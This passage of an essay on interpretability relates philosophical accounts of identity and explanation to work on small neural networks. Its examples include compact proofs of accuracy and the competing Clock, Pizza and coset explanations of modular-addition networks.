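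Block and Stalnaker also argue that an identity can remove the need for an explanation. They imagine historians in the distant future, some of whom study Mark Twain and others Samuel Clemens. When the two groups compare notes, they are amazed that both men did the same things on the same days. Once they learn that Clemens was Twain, they have no coincidence left to explain. Similarly, one interpretability team might find a direction by comparing refused requests with answered ones, while another finds a dictionary entry with a sparse autoencoder, and both turn out to be active on the same prompts. Researchers would need to look for a mechanism that keeps the two in step if they lie 40 degrees apart, but not if they are the same direction.

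Morris thinks that if an identity helps to explain other facts, we can reasonably ask why it holds. Identity theorists commonly say this question makes no sense, since a thing just is itself. But Morris argues that if "water is H₂O" meant only that water is what it is, it could hardly help to explain why cooling makes water freeze. He concedes that the answers may be shallow, as when we derive "Mark Twain is Sam Clemens" from two other identities about Samuel Langhorne.

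Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend the view that a reductive explanation requires the higher-level truths to follow from the lower-level ones by reasoning alone. For water, they would combine the discovery that H₂O is the clear, odourless liquid around us with an analysis of "water" as the clear, odourless liquid around us. Block and Stalnaker doubt that such analyses are available for most words, but we can supply one for the pair-comparing network. We can define "compares the pair" as "is zero if the two numbers are equal, is above zero if they differ, and carries no other difference that affects the answer". We can then establish the identification by calculating from the matrices, without having to infer it from how much it would explain. There is no agreed analysis of "honesty", so for a claim like "this direction is honesty", researchers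 still need that kind of inference, which is the kind Block and Stalnaker rely on.

### Identities as hypotheses

Kim also denies that scientists explain correlations by identities. *Hypothetical Identities* (Eronen, 2014) quotes him as saying that they usually find a single process underlying both things or a common cause of both. Networks contain many common causes. For example, an earlier component may cause both a model's refusal of a request and the activation of a direction. The direction would then be active whenever the model refuses, but it would be wrong to take it for the refusal mechanism.

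Eronen agrees with Kim about correlations but not about identities in general. He points to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1865 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Maxwell's reason was that the two had nearly the same speed. He did not argue that they always occur together, and that would not have been enough to justify the claim. Every animal with a heart has a circulatory system, for example, but having a heart is not the same property as having a circulatory system.

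Robert McCauley and William Bechtel developed a theory of this use of identities in 2001, called "heuristic identity theory". On their account, scientists assume an identity early and let it guide their research. If A is B, whatever is true of A must be true of B, so every known property of one becomes a prediction about the other. Light refracts, reflects and interferes with itself, so if light is an electromagnetic wave, other electromagnetic waves should do the same. Heinrich Hertz confirmed in the 1880s that they do.

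Eronen's second example is a unification that was still incomplete when he wrote. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick found rare cells in the cat's retina that respond sluggishly to light and become more active as it gets brighter. Other researchers later found retinal cells containing the pigment melanopsin, which are about as rare and behave in much the same way. The two groups are very probably the same cells, but nobody had yet checked that each has all the properties of the other.

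This answers Kim better than the two senses of "explain" do. Researchers who identify dictionary entry 4,112 with the refusal direction must expect that removing it will stop refusals, that it will be active on harmful requests in French as well as in English, and that further training which makes the model refuse less will weaken it or its effects. Any of these predictions could turn out false. A researcher who claims only that the entry is active on refused prompts in a certain data set has made none of them. Kim may be right that identities are rewriting rules, but writing "B" for "A" in every true sentence about A produces sentences about B, many of which nobody has tested.

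But the list is useful only to someone who doesn't already know what is true of B. Broad's archangel would gain nothing from it, and Kim's argument seems right about a reader who has both descriptions in full. For everyone else, the benefit depends on how many separate facts an identity connects.

### Counting independent facts

Michael Friedman turned this idea into a theory of explanation in 1974. Before the kinetic theory of gases, physicists had to accept several laws without explanation, including Boyle's law about pressure and volume and Graham's law about how fast gases diffuse. The kinetic theory let them derive these laws from the mechanics of molecules, which they needed anyway. According to Friedman, we understand the world better when we have to accept fewer independent facts without explanation.

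A theory that treats explanation as unification needs a way to count facts, because joining ten laws with "and" turns them into a single statement. Friedman counted only atomic statements. A statement is atomic if you can't divide it into parts that are together equivalent to it, where you could have good grounds to accept each part without having good grounds to accept the whole. "Boyle's law and Graham's law" is not atomic, since you could have evidence for either law alone. Friedman measured a body of knowledge by the smallest number of atomic statements equivalent to it. On Friedman's account, a law explains its consequences if adding it reduces this number.

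Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that on Friedman's definitions only an atomic statement can explain anything. Physicists derive the law for a gas that expands without gaining or losing heat from the Boyle–Charles law together with the first law of thermodynamics. These two laws have separate evidence, so their conjunction isn't atomic, and Friedman's theory excludes an ordinary scientific explanation. Wesley Salmon later pointed out that atomic statements are also hard to find. You can divide the law of gravitation into a law for planets and a law for small objects, with different evidence for each. You can divide the claim that an attention head attends to the largest number in a list in the same way, into one claim about numbers below 32 and another about the rest.

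Kitcher therefore counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is a derivation with some of its terms replaced by blanks, plus instructions for filling them in. On his account, the best way to organise what we know derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. He also required the patterns to be stringent, so the instructions must limit what can go in the blanks. Otherwise a single pattern could be used to derive any conclusion: "God wants it to be the case that ___, and whatever God wants is the case, so ___."

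Induction heads provide a pattern of this kind. The derivation "the head finds the last place where this token occurred and raises the probability of whatever came next" can be applied to a string of letters, a surname or a line of code. It is fairly stringent because its predictions are wrong if the model continues some other way. "This component does whatever the task requires" fits every component of every network, so it has the same fault as the pattern about God. Kitcher did not say how to weigh having fewer patterns, having more stringent ones and reaching more conclusions against each other. For a network, it is often easier to measure how much work a reorganisation saves.

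### Fewer checks for the same result

Suppose each input of the pair-comparing network is a whole number from 0 to 9, and someone wants to be certain that every answer is right. She could run all 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations of inputs, but each fact she uses about the network's structure reduces the work needed.

| What she uses | Checks |
|---|---|
| Nothing but inputs and outputs | 10,000 |
| Each pair has its own two units in the first hidden layer | 100 + 100 + 361 = 561 |
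| Also, only the sum of each pair's units matters later | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

In the second row, she checks each pair's units on all 100 possible pairs of values. The signed difference between two values can take 19 values, so the rest of the network can receive 19 × 19 = 361 combinations from the two pairs. In the third row, she ignores the sign, so each difference has only ten possible values, which leaves 100 combinations for the step that combines them. To justify ignoring the sign, she has to confirm that the first two rows of W2 are identical and that the last two are identical to each other, which means comparing eight pairs of numbers.

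These eight comparisons also justify the claim that H₁ and H₂ together compare the first pair. The claim only regroups known facts, but it makes 261 checks unnecessary. If the rows had been different, the claim would have been false and those checks could not have been skipped. With 100 possible values per input, testing every combination takes 100 million runs, while the divided check takes only 30,000.

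If a and b are the two absolute differences, as before, the output is 0 when both are 0. When only one is 0, the output is 0.01 times the other, which is above 0. When neither is 0 and a is the larger, the value before the last ReLU is 0.01a − 1.99b, which is above 0 only if a is more than 199 times b. So the network is right about any numbers, provided that neither non-zero difference is more than 199 times the other. For the pairs (200, 0) and (1, 0), it gives the wrong answer, "different". Algebra reveals this limit, but the 10,000 runs with small numbers would not have, because they would all have come out correct.

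### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted the work in this way for networks with learned weights. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers each had one layer with one attention head and differed only in their random starting point. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

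An attention head gives each number in the sequence a share of its attention and outputs a mixture of what it reads from them, in those proportions. Gross and colleagues worked out from the weights that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number 10 below the maximum gets about 200,000 times less attention than the maximum. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only when all four numbers in the sequence are that small. This happens in about one sequence in 7,000. A direct path from the last number to the output contributes almost nothing.

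They then used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument establishes that, for any network of this architecture, the calculation gives a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The calculation is by far the longer part, so they measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic operations it takes. Wherever their account left something unexplained, they assumed the values that would do the most damage. They tried 102 strategies, of which these are a selection:

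| Strategy | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention | 2²², or 4 million | 67.5% |
| Cheapest bounds on attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic strategy works because the head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on every sequence that contains only the original sequence's maximum, its last number and at most one other of its values, it must also be right on the original. So it is enough to check triples of values, assuming the worst-case order. This uses only a small part of the account and cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

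The sub-cubic strategies do not go through the triples. Because numbers well below the maximum receive little attention, Gross and colleagues could assume the worst about all of them at once. They also used averaging to split quantities into a large part that varies with one number and a small remainder that varies with another, and assumed the worst only about the remainder. Without this step, the guarantee falls by half. In the strategy with simplified attention, they replaced the table of attention scores with a much simpler one that depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

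The general argument holds for every network with this architecture, so a false account of the mechanism can only make the guarantee weak, not false. The tightness of the bound therefore indicates how accurate the account is. Gross and colleagues tested this by comparing networks that the simplified attention table fit more or less closely. With one strategy, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in how tight the bound was, which they describe as the clearest of the trends they plotted.

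They also measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. The count falls from about a billion for full enumeration to some 16,000 for the cubic proof and to between 4,000 and 8,000 for the others. They conclude that shorter proofs require more understanding. At this size, though, the other strategies all take two to four million operations, while their guarantees range from 70% to almost nothing. Most of the evidence for the link between length and understanding seems to come from the large gaps between enumeration, the cubic proof and the rest.

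The method breaks down when small errors accumulate. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and the error stayed small when Gross and colleagues simplified the finished table. But when they simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combine in the worst way, which made the guarantee worthless. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 10 if their signs are random. In a real network the errors mostly cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why. Since larger networks have many more steps, this could make proofs of this kind unworkable for them. Gross and colleagues suggest proving guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst one.

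They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They had worked out the mechanism by ordinary inspection of the weights, and they used the proofs to measure how good that account was.

Later, Yip and colleagues (2024) found a short bound for a kind of layer that the original transformers lacked. Wu and colleagues (2024) used proofs of this type to decide between rival accounts of networks that compute group operations. Both teams worked with small networks and mathematical tasks.

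### Real patterns

Nobody is close to proving such bounds for a large language model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a looser test in "Real Patterns" (1991), by which a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it item by item. One of his examples was a striped image with some of its dots changed at random. If the image has 1,000 dots, a full list needs 1,000 bits. If 10 dots are changed, and it takes 100 bits to describe the stripes and 10 bits to locate each changed dot, the total is 200 bits. If half the dots are changed, the corrections take more bits than the full list, and the stripes are no longer a pattern in the image.

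On this view, a description can be about something real without being exact. Dennett also accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. This position is easier to accept for beliefs and desires, his main interest, than for circuits, if one wants to say that a single circuit is *the* mechanism of a behaviour.

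Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald apply Dennett's idea to language models. They hold that the structures linguists describe are real patterns in the behaviour of both people and models, even if no circuit in a brain or network corresponds to them. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they answer critics of this view, including Nefdt and Ladyman, who object that it reverses Dennett's example. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complex patterns, whereas in Futrell and Mahowald's picture a tidy grammar sits on top of a messy network. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are the better comparison. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to the belief, but saying that they have it still helps us predict what they will say.

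Another critic, Raphaël Millière, accepts the real-patterns account but thinks it understates what interpretability can discover about the algorithms models use. Futrell and Mahowald welcome such work but are less hopeful that it will clearly show which algorithms are the real ones. They also warn that a flexible enough method can find structure that isn't in the network.

The two examples in this dispute suit different kinds of identification. Anyone can point to the cells that make up a glider in the Game of Life, and changing those cells changes what the glider does. The claim "these heads are the circuit for copying" is similar, and a researcher who can't locate the heads has to withdraw it. The claim "the model has learned subject–verb agreement" is more like the claim about the moon. It can be true, and save a linguist much description, whatever the mechanism turns out to be. Both claims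 pass Dennett's test if they shorten the description of the data, but the data for agreement could be sentences alone, while the data for a circuit must include activations and the results of interventions.

### Length and other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to say what else researchers should want from an identification. They collect virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give most of them a formula. For a theory T about observations x₁ to xₙ, they define unification as

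Unif(T) = average of log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | T) / (P(x₁ | T) × … × P(xₙ | T)) ]

where the average is over the data one would expect if T were true. The numerator is the probability of all the observations together, and the denominator is what the probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other.

Suppose that two directions are each active on half of all prompts. If T treats them as unrelated, it assigns a probability of ¼ (½ × ½) to both being active, and it scores 0. If T treats them as the same direction, the probability is ½. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, as it is when both are inactive, so the score is one bit per prompt, using base-2 logarithms. The score can quantify the historians' discovery about Mark Twain in the same way. A theory on which the two directions are always active on the same prompts but are not identical would also score one bit. The identity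 adds predictions about other properties, but these affect the score only if the observations include those properties.

A false theory can have a high score too, because the average assumes that the theory is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore pair unification with "co-explanation", which is the same comparison made on the data actually observed. They also ask whether a theory predicts data that weren't available when somebody proposed it, which they call fruitfulness, and whether it is hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve the value of

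log(accuracy) − complexity

Here "accuracy" means the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. Adding a clause to fit one awkward result improves accuracy but makes the explanation more complex, so the clause has to account for enough data to outweigh the added complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their framework of explanatory virtues to four methods and find that the field often neglects simplicity and unification. Compact proofs do well because they take account of many of the virtues. Jaburi had contributed to one of the proofs in the paper by Gross and colleagues. The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a scoring system. It marks simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but researchers still have to decide for themselves when each of two explanations is better on some of these.

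A single scale would avoid that problem. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose description length:

L(network) = L(explanation) + L(network | explanation)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second is the number needed to correct it until it matches what the network does. Their sum has the same form as the bit count for the striped image. Statisticians usually minimise this sum, because their data are noisy and a perfect fit would suggest that the explanation had fitted the noise. Researchers who have the network's weights face no such noise, so Gauderis and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it.

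They require the explanation of each part to contain enough to rebuild that part's behaviour to within the permitted error, as well as matching the network's outputs. This excludes labels such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part but can't be used to rebuild any of them. They also propose "compressive refinement", dividing the network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. For example, a model might classify animals and their colours with two entangled mechanisms, which the refinement separates. The 20-degree rotation that separated two mixed yes-or-no values is a small example of such a refinement. They derive conditions under which shortening the network's structure guarantees a shorter explanation of it, and suggest that this is why methods that reward sparsity tend to find parts that people can understand.

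### What to count as length

The length of a description depends on the language. In Python, the task of the pair-comparing network can be written in 18 characters, (x1==x2)==(x3==x4), or 144 bits at eight bits per character. In a language with a built-in command for comparing two pairs, it would take a single symbol. By a standard theorem, if you can translate one programming language into another, the shortest descriptions of any object in the two languages differ by no more than the length of the translator. That difference matters little for objects with very long descriptions. But if one account of a circuit takes 500 bits, its rival takes 700, and the translator takes a few thousand, changing the language could reverse which account is shorter.

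Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. They accept that these measures may rank explanations differently. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, assumptions and computing power. Researchers can at least choose the language for writing explanations before they look at the network, so that nobody can later add a command just to make an explanation shorter.

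A full description must also include the mapping between the explanation and the network. The 144 bits describe the task but not H₁ or H₂, which can be assigned in one sentence for the hand-made network. In GPT-2 small, the activations passed between layers have 768 dimensions, so specifying a direction takes 768 numbers and specifying a full rotation takes 294,528. The description of such a rotation is far longer than most of the algorithms that researchers have proposed using it to find. If researchers report only the algorithm's length, they leave out most of the description, and a more flexible mapping could contain the whole solution to the task by itself.

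Compact proofs include much of this work, because the calculation has to find the important directions in the weights before it can use them. They don't include the months that people spend looking for the right strategy. The definition of rebuilding that Gauderis and colleagues use is more vulnerable to this problem, since by itself it requires only that some method of reconstruction exists. If that method could be a lookup table, the label "part 17" would count as a perfect explanation of part 17, so the length of the table has to be counted too.

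A short description can also be useless. The 151 transformers that find the largest of four numbers were trained with the same code and different random seeds. On identical hardware, the code and a seed reproduce any of these models exactly, so together they are a very short description of all its weights, but they contain nothing about attending to the largest number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reject this description because they accept only explanations that trace the causal steps inside the model, but their reason is then that requirement rather than the description's length. Another way to exclude it is to limit the reader's computing time, as Finzi and colleagues do, because a reader with only the code and seed must repeat the whole training run before predicting anything.

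In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest that the code used to train a neural network may be the best explanation of it we can hope for. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and after any small number of rules the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise objects or use language to be more like Go, because these networks have learned facts about a complicated world. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones, but no principle generates all these facts. They report that researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled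 photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and that a person could not understand even the compressed versions.

Lillicrap and Kording also reject a popular comparison between brains and gases. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas the cells of a brain may all differ, and some carry traces of events from long ago. They consider a description of a trained network good if someone could use it to write a working network without training. The description of the pair-comparing network meets this standard, since the weights were simple enough to choose by hand, but no description of a language model comes close.

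Their argument is about descriptions of a whole network, but most identifications cover only a part. A model may need millions of separate facts and still look them up in the same few ways. Lillicrap and Kording divide the brain similarly, into compact principles and data that can't be compressed. If language models divide like this too, identifying the lookup mechanism could replace a very large number of separate observations, even though a complete account of the model would be nearly as long as its list of weights. It would not give the kind of guarantee Gross and colleagues wanted, because a proof about the model's overall accuracy has to use the worst case for every fact it leaves out.

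## Rival identifications of networks trained on modular addition

Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism is about networks that have learned facts about a complicated world. A network that has learned only arithmetic might be simple enough to describe in full, and since 2023 several groups have published descriptions of networks trained on modular addition. These descriptions disagree, although the networks are nearly alike and in one case have the same weights. So we can ask whether each description ruled out something people could reasonably have believed or restated accepted results.

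Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1 because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and the team analysed the network's internal workings to explain it.

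They concluded that the network adds angles. The numbers are spaced equally around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. The whole number k, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers go around the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbours are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°. Since a full turn leads back to the same point, this is the same position as 51.4°, the angle of 1, which is the remainder when 3 + 5 is divided by 7.

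The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so a is the point (cos wa, sin wa). Adding two angles then takes multiplication:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 3 and 5, the first line gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62 and the second gives 0.78, which are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°. The network then computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer c:

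cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. This last step doesn't require multiplying activations, since cos wc and sin wc can be fixed weights.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. These are the scores for 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7:

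| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer does fairly well at one frequency and badly at the other two.

Some of the evidence for this algorithm comes from the weights. The embedding, the table that turns each number into a list of activations, consists almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, five of which the rest of the network uses. The matrix that leads from the 512 units to the outputs consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along these ten directions, cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b) explains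 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's complete output, a table of 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores.

Intervening on the network gave results consistent with its weights. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably. Removing everything but the five frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. Erasing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

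This rules out a plausible alternative, that the network had become a lookup table for the pairs. The result is a deduction, like Cole's factors, but the team also used it to find the order in which the parts developed, which the final weights don't contain. They computed two further losses at earlier stages of training. The restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the outputs, and the excluded loss with only those five removed. If a network relies on memorised pairs, removing five frequencies should hardly affect its performance on them.

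For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, which showed that the trigonometric mechanism was already forming, although the ordinary loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy jumped only when the training procedure's penalty on large weights removed the rest of the memorised solution. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve would probably have guessed that the network found the method at the jump.

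The two measures can be calculated only after training, because you need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when a jump will happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether other networks use it. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. Model A's attention was fixed to give every position the same weight, while Model B had ordinary attention. Both models reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles, so it would have been natural to call both Clocks.

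But Model A has a problem with the multiplication. Ordinary attention multiplies what it reads by a share that itself depends on the input, so it can produce products such as cos wa cos wb. Fixed attention can only add. The simplest thing to do with two points on a circle is to average them, and the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This point lies in the direction of *half* the summed angle, or in exactly the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle solves both problems, because two opposite directions coincide once you double them. The network can double an angle approximately by using

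|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and absolute values are easy for it, since two ReLU units add up to one, as in the pair-comparing network.

For 3 and 5 with a modulus of 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27). The difference between the absolute values of its coordinates, 0.29, is the horizontal coordinate of the result. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the vertical coordinate, 0.38. The point (0.29, 0.38) lies at 52.7°, close to the correct answer's angle of 51.4°. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle, where the midpoints for each answer lie in two opposite slices.

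The scores of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)

With a modulus of 7, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all four. The Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, because the midpoint between the two numbers moves towards the centre as they get further apart on the circle. So the test for distinguishing the two is whether the strength of the output depends on a − b.

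In Model A, the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs, a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured this with "distance irrelevance", the variation in that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation over all pairs. A lower value means the score depends more on the difference, and it was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. When they isolated single circles in Model A's embedding, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

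This is a discovery about Model A, and it also changes how strongly earlier evidence supports the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock's cosines explained 81% of the variance in artificial outputs built to follow the Pizza formula exactly. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza could easily have taken 81% as good support for the Clock. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is well above that, but nobody could have known that it needed to exceed 81% until someone had written down the Pizza formula.

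Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of attention between the two models. The runs switched from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. They also found networks of neither type. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. The debate that followed is about the networks with circular embeddings.

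### Representations and cosets

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the same set. Among other requirements, every member must have a member that undoes it. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form a larger group, because doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all such groups in the same way. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every member so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two members. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by wa and wb, and the comparison gives the cosine of w(a+b−c)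 again. The proposal therefore only restates the Clock in more general language for modular addition, but it made a new claim about shuffles that could be false.

The best-known challenge came from Stander and colleagues in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander's team examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. A coset is a block of group members that share a certain property, such as the 24 of the 120 shuffles of five cards that put the queen on top. The queen will be on top after two shuffles if the first puts her in the position that the second brings to the top. Both conditions can be checked from the cosets the shuffles belong to, and enough such checks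 leave only one possible combined shuffle.

The two accounts overlap. We can write each shuffle as a 5 × 5 grid, with a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle moves the card in position j to position i, and a 0 everywhere else. These grids are a representation, since multiplying two of them gives the grid of the combined shuffle. One entry of the product is 1 exactly when the queen ends up on top, so a network that computes this entry is both testing for a coset and doing part of a matrix multiplication. Researchers still dispute whether networks carry out the whole multiplication or only run separate coset tests.

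McCracken and colleagues think the representation account has been refuted as a universal one, but they are not neutral, since their own theory requires cosets to appear everywhere. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues concluded that each side was partly right. Their combined account is more than a compromise because they turned it into a compact proof, which would have been weak if the account were badly wrong.

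Networks trained on modular multiplication add angles, as networks trained on modular addition do. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed this just by listing the numbers in a different order. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in these networks and found every frequency at once, so multiplication seemed to need a different and messier algorithm. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so we can give these numbers the positions 0 to 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their positions, 2 and 3, to get position 5. That position holds the number 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the same weights are read in this order, the embedding has only a few frequencies, and the units fall into clean groups by frequency.

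Reordering the numbers adds no information about the weights. For any prime modulus, some reordering turns the multiplication table (without 0) into an addition table, so the existence of such an order is not evidence about the network either. But the weights could have looked just as messy in the new order. They look less messy, which is evidence against the messier algorithm.

### One template for all of them

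Before 2025, these results seemed to count against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data end up with similar circuits. If one small task produces Clocks, Pizzas and several unexplained solutions, researchers may have to analyse every network from scratch. McCracken and colleagues argue that these networks differ only superficially and all follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

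The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets you split a modular sum into smaller ones. To add 8 and 11 with a modulus of 15, you can work with 3 and 5 separately. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, and 4 is the only number below 15 with both remainders. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so the answer is the one number below 15 that is in both cosets. The exact method can't split a modulus of 59 or 113, because both are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle of a given frequency.

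In the table for 3 + 5, the positive scores belong to 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, to 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2, and to 1, 3 and 6 at k = 3. Only 1 is in all three sets. Nanda's team would add up the columns and McCracken's would intersect the sets, but both would use the same 21 numbers. The Pizza's extra factor is never negative, so it doesn't change which scores are positive, and the template also covers Pizza networks.

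McCracken and colleagues prove that units in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, but this result reorganises what their proof already assumes, which is that each unit computes a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b. A wave is always positive on some run of neighbouring values. The assumption about waves could have been false, and they tested it by replacing units with fitted waves in many networks, usually with no loss of accuracy. Perfect accuracy alone would not have confirmed the assumption, because *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture of the two all solve the task perfectly if they are wide enough.

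McCracken and colleagues also offer predictions as well as new vocabulary. They prove that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of a million, 13 are enough. Earlier work had found that simpler networks use every available frequency, which is about half the modulus. When McCracken and colleagues trained Clock-type, Pizza-type and plain networks over a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding to the simpler networks made them switch from many frequencies to few, though why this happens is an open question.

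They also trained networks with a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, and all the architectures favoured the frequencies that produce those cosets. An account in terms of waves does not obviously explain this preference, so the preference is the best evidence that the comparison with the theorem is more than a choice of wording.

### Did anyone ever find a Clock?

In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong's team had published as typical examples and examined the values entering the ReLU units. In Zhong's version of the Clock, attention adds the angles before this point, so the values for one frequency should form a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point. In the Pizza, the values should be midpoints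 that fill a disc. The values filled a disc in both networks, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

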